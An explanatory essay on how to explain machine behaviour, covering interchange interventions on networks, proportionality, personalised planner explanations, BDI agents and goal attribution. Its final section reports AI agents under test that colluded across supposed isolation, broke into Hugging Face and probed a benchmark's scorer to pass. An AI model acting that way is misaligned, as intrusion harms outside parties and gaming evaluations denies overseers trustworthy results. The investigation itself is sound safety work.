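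Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, repeated the experiment with a three-layer network that had 16 units per layer and solved the puzzle more than 99% of the time. With maps limited to rotations, they saw the same pattern as the original researchers. The accuracy of the coarse model that checks both pairs fell substantially in the third layer, which suggested that the results of the two checks were harder to access there. They also tested a rival coarse model that stores a copy of the first object and computes the answer from it in one step. Its accuracy stayed at around 50%, about what guessing would achieve on a yes-or-no question.

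### Maps that do too much

The porter's description of the robot scored 12 out of 16, but anyone can raise this to 16 just by changing the map so that "the left reading is 2 or more" translates "the readings add up to 4 or more". The description then contributes nothing, because the map contains the robot's whole rule.

Sutter and colleagues proved that the same trick works on neural networks. If the map is unrestricted, any algorithm that solves a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it, under fairly mild conditions. The possible inputs must be countable, as texts are. Different inputs must produce different activations in every layer. Each layer must be able to produce every possible output, given the right activations. The network must also be big enough for the algorithm's steps to fit into it in order. Under these conditions, a complicated enough map can in effect identify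 the input from the activations, compute the algorithm's answer after the swap, and put in activations that produce that answer.

The theorem assumes that the network can do the task, but the experiments didn't require this. An untrained network has random connections and can't solve anything. Yet with the most complex map, Sutter and colleagues reached an interchange accuracy of over 80% on an untrained version of the network for the puzzle about pairs. They also tested language models from the Pythia family, with between 31 million and 410 million adjustable connections, on completing sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. The coarse model had one internal variable, for whether the giver was named first or second. Only the two larger models learned the task, but the coarse model matched untrained models of every size with 100% accuracy. These scores can't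 be evidence of how the untrained models solve the task, because those models have learned nothing.

The most common reply is to restrict the map. If researchers allow only rotations, or only linear maps (which can also stretch and skew the space), the theorem no longer applies. This restriction may be the right one, because later parts of the network can easily use information that a linear map can extract. The language model results fit this idea. With linear maps, the accuracy came close to 100% only in the fully trained model and roughly followed the model's own success at the task during training. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they can't turn the intuition into an argument. They advise using linear maps when there is reason to believe that the network stores the relevant information linearly. They also think there is strong evidence that networks store some concepts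 non-linearly. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept this for some small networks, but in 2025 they knew of no large pretrained language model that stored a causal variable non-linearly.

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem's conclusion that, in a minimal sense, the network implements all those algorithms, because the map does let someone control the network in the way each algorithm describes. But they deny that every such algorithm is a good explanation. People want to know what a system will do in cases they haven't seen, and they can't predict this from a map tailored to the known cases. The experiments of Sutter and colleagues support this. Accuracy was low when the test sentences contained different names from the sentences used to find the map. By contrast, Geiger, Harding and Icard cite work by Huang and colleagues, who used only linear maps and found that locating a causal variable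 helped to predict how a model would handle altered versions of a task. For the robot, the equivalent would be to settle what "obstacle" means using some pairs of readings and then test the description on the rest.

Restricting the map doesn't remove the problem entirely. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied how the 8-billion-connection version of the language model Llama 3.1 adds two-digit numbers. A plausible coarse model has a variable for whether to carry a one. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 has a carry, because 7 + 4 is more than 9, but 18 + 11 = 29 doesn't. Copying the "no carry" state from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. The researchers couldn't find a carry variable in Llama using rotations alone. When they used a slightly more flexible map, which also stretched and skewed two of the dimensions, they found one that changed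 the answers as predicted in a large share of cases.

The researchers then deleted those two dimensions from the model's activations. If the model had been using them to carry, its addition should have become less accurate. But it still got 98.8% of the sums right, compared with 99.1% before, and deleting two dimensions at random left it at 99.12% on average. The researchers concluded that the map had found two unrelated directions, one that separates sums with a carry from sums without, and one that shifts the model's answer. The map had joined them, so swapping the first moved the second. The same kind of map could also use the carry direction to shift answers by amounts other than ten, which no sensible method of addition would do.

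By swapping a language model's internal states, researchers made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural, which it never does in English. When they ran the same analysis on a real rule, that a plural subject takes a plural verb, the direction that separated the inputs lined up with the direction that changed the output. In the gender example and another spurious case, the two directions were perpendicular. Swapping therefore shows that a researcher can use a state to control the output, but not that the model normally uses it that way. Deleting the state is a useful second check, but it isn't conclusive because language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

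## Choosing the level of detail for a given listener

Several descriptions of a machine can be true at once, so an explainer needs a reason besides truth to choose one. The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave a well-known example in the 1970s. A board has a round hole one inch across and a square hole one inch wide, and a cubical peg slightly under an inch wide goes through the square hole but not the round one. In principle, a physicist could explain this by calculating the motion of every particle in the peg and the board. Putnam preferred to say that both are rigid, and that the peg is small enough for the square hole but too wide from corner to corner for the round one. This explanation works for a steel peg or a wooden one because it leaves out details that don't affect the result.

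### Neither too specific nor too broad

In 1992, the philosopher Stephen Yablo proposed that a cause should be "proportional" to its effect, meaning that it should include enough to bring about the effect and nothing more. *Proportionality* (2021), an essay on the idea, gives his example of Sophie, a pigeon trained to peck only at red targets. She sees a scarlet target and pecks. "The target was red" is a proportional explanation. "The target was scarlet" is too specific, because she would also have pecked at a crimson one, and "The target was coloured" is too broad, because she ignores blue targets.

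The delivery robot's stop with readings of 2 and 2 and a full battery works the same way. An answer is proportional if the robot stops whenever the answer is true and drives on whenever it is false. With a full battery, there are 16 pairs of readings to check:

| Answer | Pairs where it is true | Robot stops in | Pairs where it is false | Robot stops in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The readings were 2 and 2" | 1 | 1 | 15 | 5 |
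| "The readings added up to 4 or more" | 6 | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| "At least one reading was above 0" | 15 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

A technician who heard only that the readings were 2 and 2 might nudge the robot sideways until they were 3 and 1, and it still wouldn't move. If she heard only that at least one reading was above 0, she might clear away everything nearby, which would work but would usually be more than necessary. She needs to hear the total to know how much she has to change.

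Yablo also made the stronger claim that the target's being red caused the peck and its being scarlet did not. An explainer doesn't need to accept this, only that "red" is the better answer when both are available.

### Objections to proportionality

Whether a cause is proportional depends on which alternatives someone compares it with. Suppose Sophie's trainers only ever show her scarlet and blue targets. She pecks at every scarlet target and no blue one, so "scarlet" fits her behaviour as well as "red" does. On the interventionist account of explanation, a cause explains an outcome if intervening on the cause would change the outcome. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, argues that the freedom to choose alternatives undermines this account, which puts too few limits on the variables an explainer may use. As a result, she argues,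 the account either gives no reason to prefer high-level explanations to low-level ones or leads to explanations that are too abstract.

An explanation can become too abstract when it has to cover every case. If people explaining why the delivery robot stopped must consider every case, including those with a low battery, they can't pick convenient alternatives. But "the readings added up to 4 or more" is then no longer proportional, because a low battery also stops the robot. "The readings added up to 4 or more or the battery was low" fits every case, and so does "its conditions for stopping were met", but a nurse couldn't learn from either whether to move the robot or charge it.

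Franklin-Hall criticised Woodward's version of proportionality. Woodward (2021) replies that the interventionist framework can help people find the right level of explanation, which is sometimes the more detailed one, depending on the facts. Other defenders appeal to the interventionist view that the purpose of explaining is to identify changes that would have led to a different outcome. A moderately abstract explanation does this best, because it is specific enough to identify something to change and general enough to show which changes would work. By that standard, "the walls were too close on both sides" is better than "its conditions for stopping were met".

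In *Against proportionality*, Sober and Shapiro criticise the proportionality requirement on the grounds that causal claims are contrastive. If every causal claim compares the cause with some alternative, the specific answer may be fine once someone states the comparison. For example, the robot stopped because the readings were 2 and 2 rather than 0 and 0, but it would also have stopped if they had been 3 and 1. Gebharter (2023), in *Quantifying proportionality and the limits of higher level causation and explanation*, lists Woodward and Weslake among those who use proportionality to defend higher-level explanations, and Bontly, Franklin-Hall and McDonnell among the critics. He adds that proportionality has been hard to define clearly and consistently.

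Proportionality is most useful for ruling out bad answers. Once someone has settled which cases to consider, it can show that "2 and 2" has too much detail and "something was near it" has too little. But the proportional answer is the same for every listener. "The readings added up to 4 or more" is proportional for both the nurse and the engineer, even though the nurse has never heard of the readings.

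### Working out what the listener doesn't know

*Hierarchical Expertise-Level Modeling for User Specific Robot-Behavior Explanations* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2018) presents a method that takes the listener's knowledge into account when explaining the behavior of robots that use a planner. The planner's model contains a list of facts that can be true or false, the facts that hold at the start, a goal, and the available actions. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the robot can perform it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. A plan works if each action's preconditions hold when the robot reaches that action and the goal holds at the end.

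In the main example, a rover on Mars has to collect a rock sample. It plans to drive to its lander, recharge, drive to the rock and take the sample. The operator expected it to drive straight to the rock, and asks why it doesn't. It recharges first because it can only sample rock when its battery is above 75%.

The method represents the operator's understanding as the rover's own planning model with some facts removed. Removing the fact "the battery is above 75%" means deleting it from the starting conditions, the goal and every action. Sampling a rock then has no battery requirement, so driving straight to the rock works in the operator's model. Removing facts this way only loosens the requirements, so every plan that works in the full model still works in the simplified one, along with some plans that the robot can't carry out.

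The rover has no information about what the operator knows. Suppose she might be unaware of four facts: whether the battery is above 25%, above 50% and above 75%, and whether the rover's storage is full. Each fact is either in her model or missing from it, which gives 16 possible models. The researchers arrange these models in a lattice, with the full model at the bottom and one more fact missing at each step up.

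Her question implies that she thinks the direct route would work, so her model must be one in which it does. If the 75% rule is the only reason the route fails, she must have one of the eight models that lack that rule.

The program doesn't need to find out which of the eight it is, because an explanation that works for someone who knows less also works for someone who knows more. It only has to check the most simplified models in which the direct route works and find the smallest set of facts that would make that route fail in all of them. Here, the only fact needed is whether the battery is above 75%. Once the operator knows that sampling requires a charge above 75%, that the battery is currently below this, and that recharging at the lander would fix it, she can see why the direct route fails. She doesn't need to know about the other two battery levels or the storage, and Sreedharan and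 colleagues warn that mentioning them could overwhelm and confuse her.

The explanation should also depend on the question. *Using state abstractions to compute personalized contrastive explanations for AI agent behavior* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2021) gives a later version of the example, in which an engineer asks why the rover doesn't drive straight to the rock and charge from its solar cells there. She evidently knows about the energy requirement, so she needs to hear instead that the solar panels aren't activated. Miller likewise writes that people who give a contrast case are implicitly pointing to the part of the model they don't understand.

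A model can be simplified by merging facts as well as by removing them. The researchers also demonstrated the method on a physical robot that was putting away groceries. The robot couldn't lift a jar of sugar onto a high shelf, so its plan relied on a person to do it. The detailed model has separate conditions for whether the robot can hold the jar in a suitable position and whether its arm can move without hitting anything. A simpler model merges these into one condition, "reachable". A lay user who asks why the robot doesn't finish the job itself is told that it can't reach. An expert who suggests a particular grip is told that holding the jar that low would make the robot collide with the table.

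### Finding the shortest explanation

One missing fact is always enough to rule out a single alternative plan, because each fact rules a plan out on its own or not at all. The problem gets harder when the listener suggests many alternatives, because each fact rules out some of them and the program has to find the fewest facts that together rule out all of them.

Finding the shortest explanation is the same as a classic problem in computer science called set cover, which asks whether k of the available sets can together include every item on a list. Sreedharan and colleagues showed that any set cover problem can be rewritten as an explanation problem, with an alternative plan for each item and a fact for each set. A fast method for finding the shortest explanation would therefore also solve set cover quickly. Set cover is NP-complete, which means a computer can quickly check a proposed solution,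 but nobody knows a method that quickly finds one in every case. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

The researchers' faster method is greedy. At each step, it picks the fact that would make the fewest changes to the listener's model per remaining alternative it rules out. This can give a longer explanation than necessary. Suppose every fact makes the same number of changes and an operator suggests six plans. One fact rules out the first three and another rules out the last three, so these two are enough. If a third fact rules out the middle four, the greedy method picks it first and then still needs the other two. Sreedharan and colleagues proved a limit on how much the greedy explanation can exceed the minimum number of changes. This limit grows only with the logarithm of the largest number of alternatives that a single fact rules out.

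They tested the methods on five standard sets of planning problems. For the rover problems with four alternatives each, an exhaustive search took an average of 204 seconds and found explanations that made about 10.9 changes to the listener's model. The greedy method took 49 seconds and made about 11.4 changes. Telling the listener every missing fact would have required about 193 changes.

The explanations are short by these numbers, but they may still be hard to follow. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that ease of understanding may also depend on how familiar the concepts are and how much else the listener has to think about. Counting changes ignores both. A listener might find one fact about calibrating motors harder than three about batteries.

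A 2021 extension of the method covers cases where the alternative would work but has a higher cost than the robot's plan. For example, a robot might be able to lift a heavy block, but only at a high cost. The explanation then has to include facts about costs. Showing that one alternative is worse may require several facts, so the greedy method no longer applies.

### Listeners who are mistaken or can't follow the reasoning

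The 2018 method assumes that the listener's model of the robot may lack facts but contains nothing false. This lets the program work out from her question what she doesn't know. If she falsely believes that the rover can recharge anywhere, she might suggest the direct route even though she knows about the 75% rule. The program would then tell her something she already knows without correcting her false belief.

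Non-experts often have false beliefs about machines. For example, a nurse might not know about a delivery robot's side sensors and wrongly believe that it stops only for things in front of it. If it stops when the corridor ahead is empty, she might blame a fault.

The 2021 version handles mistaken beliefs by treating the listener as possibly wrong about any fact in the robot's model, so her question no longer reveals how much she understands. The program instead looks for facts that would rule out her alternative whatever else she believes. For the operator who thinks the rover can recharge anywhere, the explanation would have to cover where it can recharge as well as how much charge it needs. This works in theory if she understands and accepts every fact in the explanation. The researchers didn't evaluate this extension separately.

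The method also assumes that listeners who have the right facts can work out what follows. This is often unrealistic, because planners solve problems that most people would find hard to understand. Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, in *Explain it as simple as possible, but no simpler* (2025), therefore simplify the robot's problem as far as possible while keeping the answer to the listener's question true. In their example, someone asks a robot chef for a cake and it replies that it can't bake one. The explanation can leave out the chance that the robot's grip will slip and the limits on how its arms can move, because even without these difficulties the robot has no whisk and so can't make the batter.

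The explanation can ignore the slips and the arms. Ignoring them only makes baking easier, so if baking is impossible in the simplified problem, it is also impossible in the real one. The robot can then take the user through an imaginary attempt that fails at the mixing step. This example, called an "explanatory witness", is for people who couldn't draw the conclusion from the simplified model alone.

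### Tests with people

In the 2021 paper, Sreedharan and colleagues also tested whether people find simplified models easier to use. Twenty-eight students played a version of Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle game, in which they had to turn on a switch before pushing anything. The students knew which actions they could take but not what the actions did or required. After each invalid move, the game displayed an explanation. Half of the students saw the complete model of the game, including every precondition, while the other half saw a reduced version built around the preconditions that had made their moves fail.

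Students who saw the reduced version finished in 163.5 seconds on average, compared with 200.9 seconds for the others. They also rated their workload lower, at 8.4 versus 10.1 on a 20-point scale, with most of the difference coming from mental demand. These results favour less detail, but the groups had only 14 students each, and the paper gives averages without a statistical test. The study also didn't test the lattice search. To keep the delay the same for both groups, the researchers picked a failed precondition at random instead of searching for the best level of detail.

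Sreedharan, Srivastava and colleagues (2019), in *Why Couldn't You do that?*, studied how to explain why a planner can't fulfil a request, such as a single taxi for four friends. Their method finds the simplest version of the problem that is still impossible, then identifies the first necessary step that can't be achieved. In the taxi example, that step is carrying three passengers, which new city rules forbid. In an online survey about delivering a package, 37 of 39 people chose an explanation that gave the impossible step, with or without an example of a failed plan, over one that listed three failed plans.

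The researchers then asked 60 other people to choose between the impossible step alone, one failed plan alone, and both together. About 75% chose an option that included the impossible step. This is weak evidence, because two of the three options included it, so random choices would have produced about 67%. Neither survey tested whether the preferred explanations helped anyone understand the planner.

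People don't always prefer explanations that leave things out. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022) compared two ways of explaining a learned policy as a whole. A complete explanation gave the policy's action in each kind of situation, while a contrastive one described only where the policy differed from the one the user expected. People generally preferred the complete explanation on at least one measure when it was no longer than the contrastive one, and there was no significant difference when the contrastive one was much shorter. Because the study compared explanations of whole policies, it doesn't settle how to explain a single action.

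### Letting the listener change the level

A program can also start with one level of detail and let the listener ask for another. *Fanoos* (Bayani and Mitsch, 2020) presents a system that answers questions about learned programs, such as neural networks, and makes its answers more or less abstract on request. Bayani and Mitsch argue that the right level depends on the person's goal as well as their background. A passenger in a self-driving car might ask what the car does when it detects a person ahead, and want to hear that it brakes if it is moving slowly enough and otherwise swerves. An engineer checking the motors might want the exact commands.

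Users can ask Fanoos when a system does something, what it does in a given situation, or which combinations of situation and action occur. To answer, Fanoos divides the possible inputs into boxes, each with a range of values for every input, and calculates which outputs each box could produce. It keeps the boxes that might match the question and splits them further where it needs more precision. It then searches a library of labelled conditions, such as "speed high", for a short list that covers the boxes. If no label fits, it gives the numerical ranges. To make an answer more abstract, it can use larger boxes or merge small ones so that broader labels can cover them.

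Fanoos can formally guarantee that its answers cover every relevant situation, although they may include some irrelevant ones. If the user adds the word "usually", Fanoos samples typical cases instead, so it can ignore situations that are possible but almost never happen. Bayani and Mitsch tried the system on a network that balances a double pendulum and on a model of how busy a computer's processor is.

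When asked "When do you stop?", the delivery robot could first give the exact sensor readings and then, if the listener asks for less detail, answer "when the walls are close on both sides or the battery is low". This describes when the robot stops in general, so the listener would still have to find out which condition applied on this occasion. They would also need to know what the labels mean. Bayani and Mitsch suggest that "high" could mean a value in the top 10% of a sample, which few users would guess.

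Asking for more or less detail every time would be tedious for someone who works with the same robot every day. Gebellí, Garrell and colleagues (2025), in *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions*, describe software that keeps a list of what each user has already learned. After each explanation, a language model extracts short statements from it, such as "The robot can be obstructed by obstacles", and adds them to the user's list. The software later estimates the chance that the user still remembers a statement as

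P = e^(−λt),

where t is the time since the software last updated the statement and λ (lambda) is the rate of forgetting. If λ is 0.1 per week, for example, the chance is 90% after one week and 67% after four. The more relevant knowledge the user probably still has, the shorter the software makes its explanation.

Gebellí and colleagues compared ways of tailoring explanations from a kitchen robot and a robot that patrols a hospital ward. In each simulated test, a user asked about two topics and then asked another question a week or a month later. The most reliable method wrote a full explanation, searched the user's list for related statements, and shortened the explanation if it found any. After a week, this method cut explanations by 39% on familiar topics and by only 2.5% on new ones. After a month, it cut those on familiar topics by 26%. A method that gave the language model the user's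 whole list in one step cut explanations by about 65% after a week, even on new topics.

The best method still found only about half of the relevant statements on the list, so it would sometimes repeat things a user already knew. Leaving out something the user doesn't know could be worse. This can happen because the list records what the robot has told someone, which they may not have understood. A nurse who misunderstood last week's explanation would get a shorter one this week and be less likely to notice her mistake. The simulated tests couldn't detect this problem because they measured length and retrieval, without real listeners. Gebellí and colleagues plan a long-term study in which only some users get personalised explanations, to see whether shorter answers make the robot easier to use without reducing people's understanding of it.

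## Goals and beliefs as causes

People rarely mention mechanisms when they explain each other's actions. If a porter leaves his trolley and hurries to the lift, a colleague will say that he wanted lunch and thought the canteen was about to close. According to the psychologist Bertram Malle, people first judge whether someone acted on purpose. If the porter trips over a cable, they cite an ordinary cause. If he acts deliberately, they usually give his reasons, which can be beliefs ("he thought it was closing"), desires ("he wanted lunch") or valuings, which are likes and preferences ("he prefers the canteen to the café"). They can also mention what led to those reasons, such as a missed breakfast.

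De Graaf and Malle proposed that machines should explain themselves in the same terms. According to Miller, they argue that people assign human-like traits to artificial agents and so will expect the same kind of explanation from them.

Gyevnar, Droop and colleagues (2025), in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, tested this with 14 short animations of traffic seen from above. In the first study, 54 people explained the actions of a highlighted car. Separate prompts asked why the car took these actions over others to reach its goal, what had influenced it, and what changes to the scene would have made it act differently. Half of the participants were told the car drove itself, and they mentioned mental states as often as the other half did.

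Another 382 people then rated the explanations, and gave significantly better ratings to those about the goal than to those about changes to the scene. The best predictor of whether they found an explanation good and trustworthy was how far they thought it referred to the car's goals, desires or intentions. The ratings measure which explanations people prefer and don't establish whether those explanations are true. The people who wrote the explanations had only watched a video, and the researchers had designed the traffic scenes.

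People don't prefer explanations that cite goals for every machine. Gyevnar and colleagues describe an experiment by Celar and Byrne with a simple program that judged whether someone was over the alcohol limit for driving. People were more satisfied with "if the person had drunk 3 units, they would be below the limit" than with a statement of what had put the person over it. Gyevnar and colleagues suggest that people may treat a system as an agent only if it is complex enough.

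### Describing a machine by its goals

In 1982, the computer scientist Allen Newell introduced the term "knowledge level" for a description that lists only what a system knows and what its goals are. Anyone using such a description assumes that the system will choose actions that should achieve its goals, given what it knows. Newell called the data structures and algorithms that produce those actions the "symbol level". Two route planners with completely different code can have the same knowledge-level description.

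The philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" is a method of predicting what something will do. The observer treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its place in the world and its purpose, and predicts that it will do whatever furthers those wants in light of those beliefs. For example, any chess player can predict that a chess program will take an undefended queen, even though nobody can follow all the positions the program examines.

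The method can work even if nothing inside the machine corresponds to the goal. Dennett recounts a programmer's complaint that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". Opponents could rely on this, although no part of the program contained such an instruction. Dennett holds that any system whose behaviour can be reliably predicted in this way has beliefs and desires. Other philosophers, such as Jerry Fodor, hold that beliefs and desires must be internal states that cause behaviour.

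An explainer can leave that dispute open, but has to distinguish prediction from causation. The delivery robot's warning lamp predicts a low-battery stop but doesn't cause it. "It did this because it wanted X" is a causal claim about a machine if some state of the machine plays the role of wanting X and changing that state alone would have changed the action.

### Programs that store their goals

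In some programs, anyone with access can make that change. A belief-desire-intention (BDI) program, for example, stores its beliefs about the world, its goals, and its intentions, which are the plans it has committed to. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (Wang, Calandra and Klös, 2025) describes how such a program chooses a plan. Each plan in its library has a trigger, a condition and a list of steps. When an event matches the trigger and the stored beliefs satisfy the condition, the program adopts the plan as an intention.

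Explaining an action then mostly means looking things up. In *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots*, Sado, Loo and colleagues (2021) describe programs that keep a log of their past beliefs, goals and actions. An algorithm selects which items from the log to mention. In their example, a boy opens a window, and the explanation can cite a belief ("he believed someone was outside") or a goal ("he wanted to see who was outside").

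Suppose the hospital installs a BDI program in its delivery robot. The robot now has the goal of getting the parcel to the ward, and it stops whenever it stores the belief "the corridor is too narrow". If a technician deletes this belief and the robot drives on in the same corridor, the belief was a cause of the stop. Citing a belief is especially useful when the belief is false. If a dirty sensor makes the robot store this belief when the corridor is wide, it is false that "the walls were too close", but it is true that "it registered the corridor as too narrow", and this explanation gives the nurse a reason to check the sensors.

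Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, shows how to find the relevant beliefs and desires. The program's goals form a tree, with each goal branching into steps to carry out or options to choose from. In the example, an agent can get free coffee from the kitchen with a staff card, better free coffee from Ann's office if she is in, or good but expensive coffee from a shop. The agent fetches its own card and goes to the kitchen. The full answer to "why did you get your own card?" has six parts:

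- It wanted kitchen coffee.
- It had its own card.
- A staff card was available.
- Ann was not in her office.
- It preferred its own card to a colleague's.
- It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

If the listener asks why the machine got its own card instead of a colleague's, the method drops whatever applies equally to both cards. The explanation that remains is that the machine had its own card and preferred to use it.

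The preferences are less well supported than the beliefs. The basic method infers them from the choice itself, treating any available option the agent didn't take as one it valued less. "It preferred kitchen coffee" then adds little to the fact that it chose kitchen coffee. Winikoff notes that the tree can also include information about what the agent values, which allows a more precise explanation. An engineer could then change a stored value and see whether the agent goes to the shop instead.

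### Which goals and beliefs people want to hear

Wang and colleagues surveyed 33 students, doctoral researchers and faculty members about a kitchen robot. Participants saw a picture of the kitchen and read up to six descriptions of the robot doing something unexpected. In one description, a user asks the robot to put the used cups in the dishwasher, but it first goes over to the dishwasher and opens it, leaving the cups on the table. Participants rated their surprise from 1 to 5, said whether they wanted an explanation, and rated how useful six possible explanations were.

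Each extra point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.9 to 5.6. According to the fitted equation, someone who was not at all surprised had about a 42% chance of wanting one, compared with about 89% for someone who chose the middle of the scale. The 120 responses in the analysis came from 33 people, so they were not all independent, and the interval may understate the true uncertainty.

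| What the explanation contained | Mean usefulness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| The action alone | 1.53 |
| The high-level goal alone | 1.59 |
| The key circumstances | 4.38 |
| The key circumstances and a redundant action | 4.06 |
| A long list of current beliefs | 3.88 |
| A long list of current intentions | 3.34 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that people want a short answer that gives the intention behind the confusing action and the circumstances that mattered. For the dishwasher, that could be "I'm opening it first because I can't open it while holding the cups."

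The low score for the bare goal seems to conflict with the driving study, where people liked explanations that mentioned goals. One likely reason for the difference is that the people who rated the driving explanations had not been told where the car was going, so they learned something from hearing the goal. The kitchen user had given the order and already knew the goal. The goal also doesn't explain why the robot didn't collect the cups first, because it would have had the same goal if it had.

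Wang and colleagues' software decides when to explain by keeping a list, for each action, of the actions a user expects next. If the robot's next action isn't on the list, it explains the action first, then adds it to the list so that it won't explain the same sequence again.

Winikoff tested whether people prefer contrastive explanations and whether these increase trust. Three groups of adults recruited online received full explanations, contrastive explanations or none. Everyone read three scenarios about a pancake-making robot and three about a search-and-rescue drone. Winikoff excluded people who failed an attention check or gave inconsistent answers about trust, which left 104 of the 161 responses.

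At the end, all the participants compared both kinds of explanation for each scenario. They preferred the contrastive one in two scenarios and the full one in two others, with no significant difference in the remaining two. Winikoff suggests that a contrastive answer disappoints people when it is based on the wrong contrast case. In one scenario, the answer explained why the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula rather than tossing it, so it left out that the pancake was ready to flip.

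Contrastive explanations produced more trust than full ones. On a 5-point scale, median trust was 3.5 for the robot and 3.67 for the drone, compared with 3.0 to 3.17 for full explanations. But people who received no explanation gave medians of 3.33 and 3.5, which did not differ significantly from either of the other groups. In two scenarios, people given no explanation were more confident that the machine had done the right thing than people given the full one. The study didn't test whether people could predict the machines' behaviour, so it can't show which group understood them best.

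### Goals that someone attributes to a network

Developers train a network by rewarding or penalising its behaviour, and observers then describe the trained network as wanting something. The network usually has no entry labelled "goal" that a technician can delete. Observers can test their description by changing the situation so that the supposed goal requires a different action, then checking whether the network's action changes accordingly.

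One version of the delivery robot learned its threshold because its developers penalised it for scraping walls. The explanation "It stopped because it wanted to avoid scraping the walls" fits its stop with readings of 2 and 2. With readings of 3 and 0, a robot with this goal should stop or move away from whatever is on its left. This robot drives on because it has only a threshold, not its developers' goal of avoiding scrapes.

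Gyevnar and colleagues note that goals make useful explanations because they are causes that hold up when circumstances change. Someone who intends to drive home will take another road if the usual one is closed. If a robot always takes the east corridor to the ward, an investigator can test whether it is pursuing a goal by blocking the corridor or moving the ward's drop-off point. A robot that finds another route or goes to the new drop-off point is acting as the goal of delivery requires, while one that only has a habit of turning east will get stuck or go to the old place.

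A failed test doesn't by itself refute the claim that a robot has a goal, because actions also depend on beliefs. A defender of the wall-avoiding description could say that the robot wants to avoid scrapes but believes that an object on only one side is harmless. This new belief needs testing too. With readings of 3 and 1 the robot stops, so the defender must add that it believes a distant object on the right makes a close one on the left dangerous. After a few more repairs, the supposed beliefs just restate the rule that the readings must add up to 4, and the goal no longer helps to predict anything.

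### Does goal talk mislead non-experts?

Even a goal that passes some tests may give a listener the wrong idea. The argument has four premises:

1. Listeners understand "it wanted X" by analogy with people.
2. If a person wants X, we expect them to look for another way if something blocks them, to stop once they have X, and to weigh X against other things they care about.
3. Many machines meet only some of these expectations.
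4. A listener without technical training can't tell which ones a particular machine meets.

Explaining a machine's action by its goal will therefore often lead non-experts to make wrong predictions, even when the goal was a cause of the action.

The driving study supports the first premise, since people referred to mental states equally often for both kinds of car. The second premise describes what makes goals informative. Whether the third is true depends on the machine. The simple delivery robot meets none of these expectations, while a robot with a planner will look for another route, but only among the actions its programmers gave it. The fourth holds for a listener who hears only the goal, but an explainer can add the machine's limits by saying, "It stops to avoid the walls, but it can miss one that is close on only one side."

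A defender of goal talk can also point out that avoiding it may not help, because someone who hears only about sensor readings may still imagine a goal, and nobody will have checked whether it is correct. Sado and colleagues suggest that showing trainees a BDI agent's actual beliefs and goals could correct their false assumptions about it.

This reply works well for programs that store their goals, because the explainer can look up the actual goal. It is weaker for a trained network whose supposed goal nobody has tested, because the explainer doesn't know which limits to mention. It is still unclear how often goal talk misleads people in practice, because the driving, kitchen and pancake studies measured people's opinions of explanations and machines, not how accurate their predictions were.

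### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were language models that could run commands and work for long periods without supervision. They were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must exploit a specified weakness in a program and capture a piece of text, called a flag, as proof. According to The Decoder, OpenAI first reported that the agents had broken in to steal solutions to the test.

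Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, judged instead that the agents' main motive was to understand how the test's automated scorer worked. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The three spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts with the help of AI models.

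The best evidence is that the agents already had the answers. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had been exchanging messages, and within hours they had found a general way to produce the flag for any task. About 700 of them still joined the attack later. Cotra told Axios that after finding the answers, the agents kept coordinating and turned their attention to the scoring system (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026).

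A mistaken belief explains why the agents continued after they had the flag. Many of them had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way. They had wrongly concluded from a paper about the test that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the flag by other means. An agent that believed this and wanted to pass would still need to know how the scorer worked, but one that only wanted the flag would have had no reason to continue.

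The agents' written reasoning also supports this. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. It found that 97 expressed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts, so these counts barely distinguish the two motives. The model labeled the scorer as the main motive for about 60% of the agents and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart, and that many agents may have wanted the transcripts for something other than solutions.

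These labels are weak evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that produced them, was also the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators had no time to check its labels closely, and they found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. A chain of thought can also be an unreliable guide to what caused an action.

Activity also declined when the attack revealed nothing useful about the scorer, as one would expect if the agents wanted to learn about it. But many of the agents, including the main coordinators, had stopped running at about the same time, probably because something outside their control shut them down. That would have reduced activity whatever their motive was.

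The evidence would have counted against the conclusion if it had shown that the agents lacked the flags when they attacked, or that they copied solutions and left without looking for information about scoring. It would also have counted against the conclusion if it had shown that the agents would have joined just as readily knowing that the scorer checked only the flag, or that they kept attacking just as hard after learning everything they needed about the scorer.

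The motive may also explain the attack as a whole better than it explains why a particular agent joined. The model labelled 25 of the 100 agents as following an assignment from another agent or a division of labour, and 21 as wanting to help their peers. Some agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them and only hoped to find something interesting. One researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which could have made them more willing to join, but the investigation didn't cover training.

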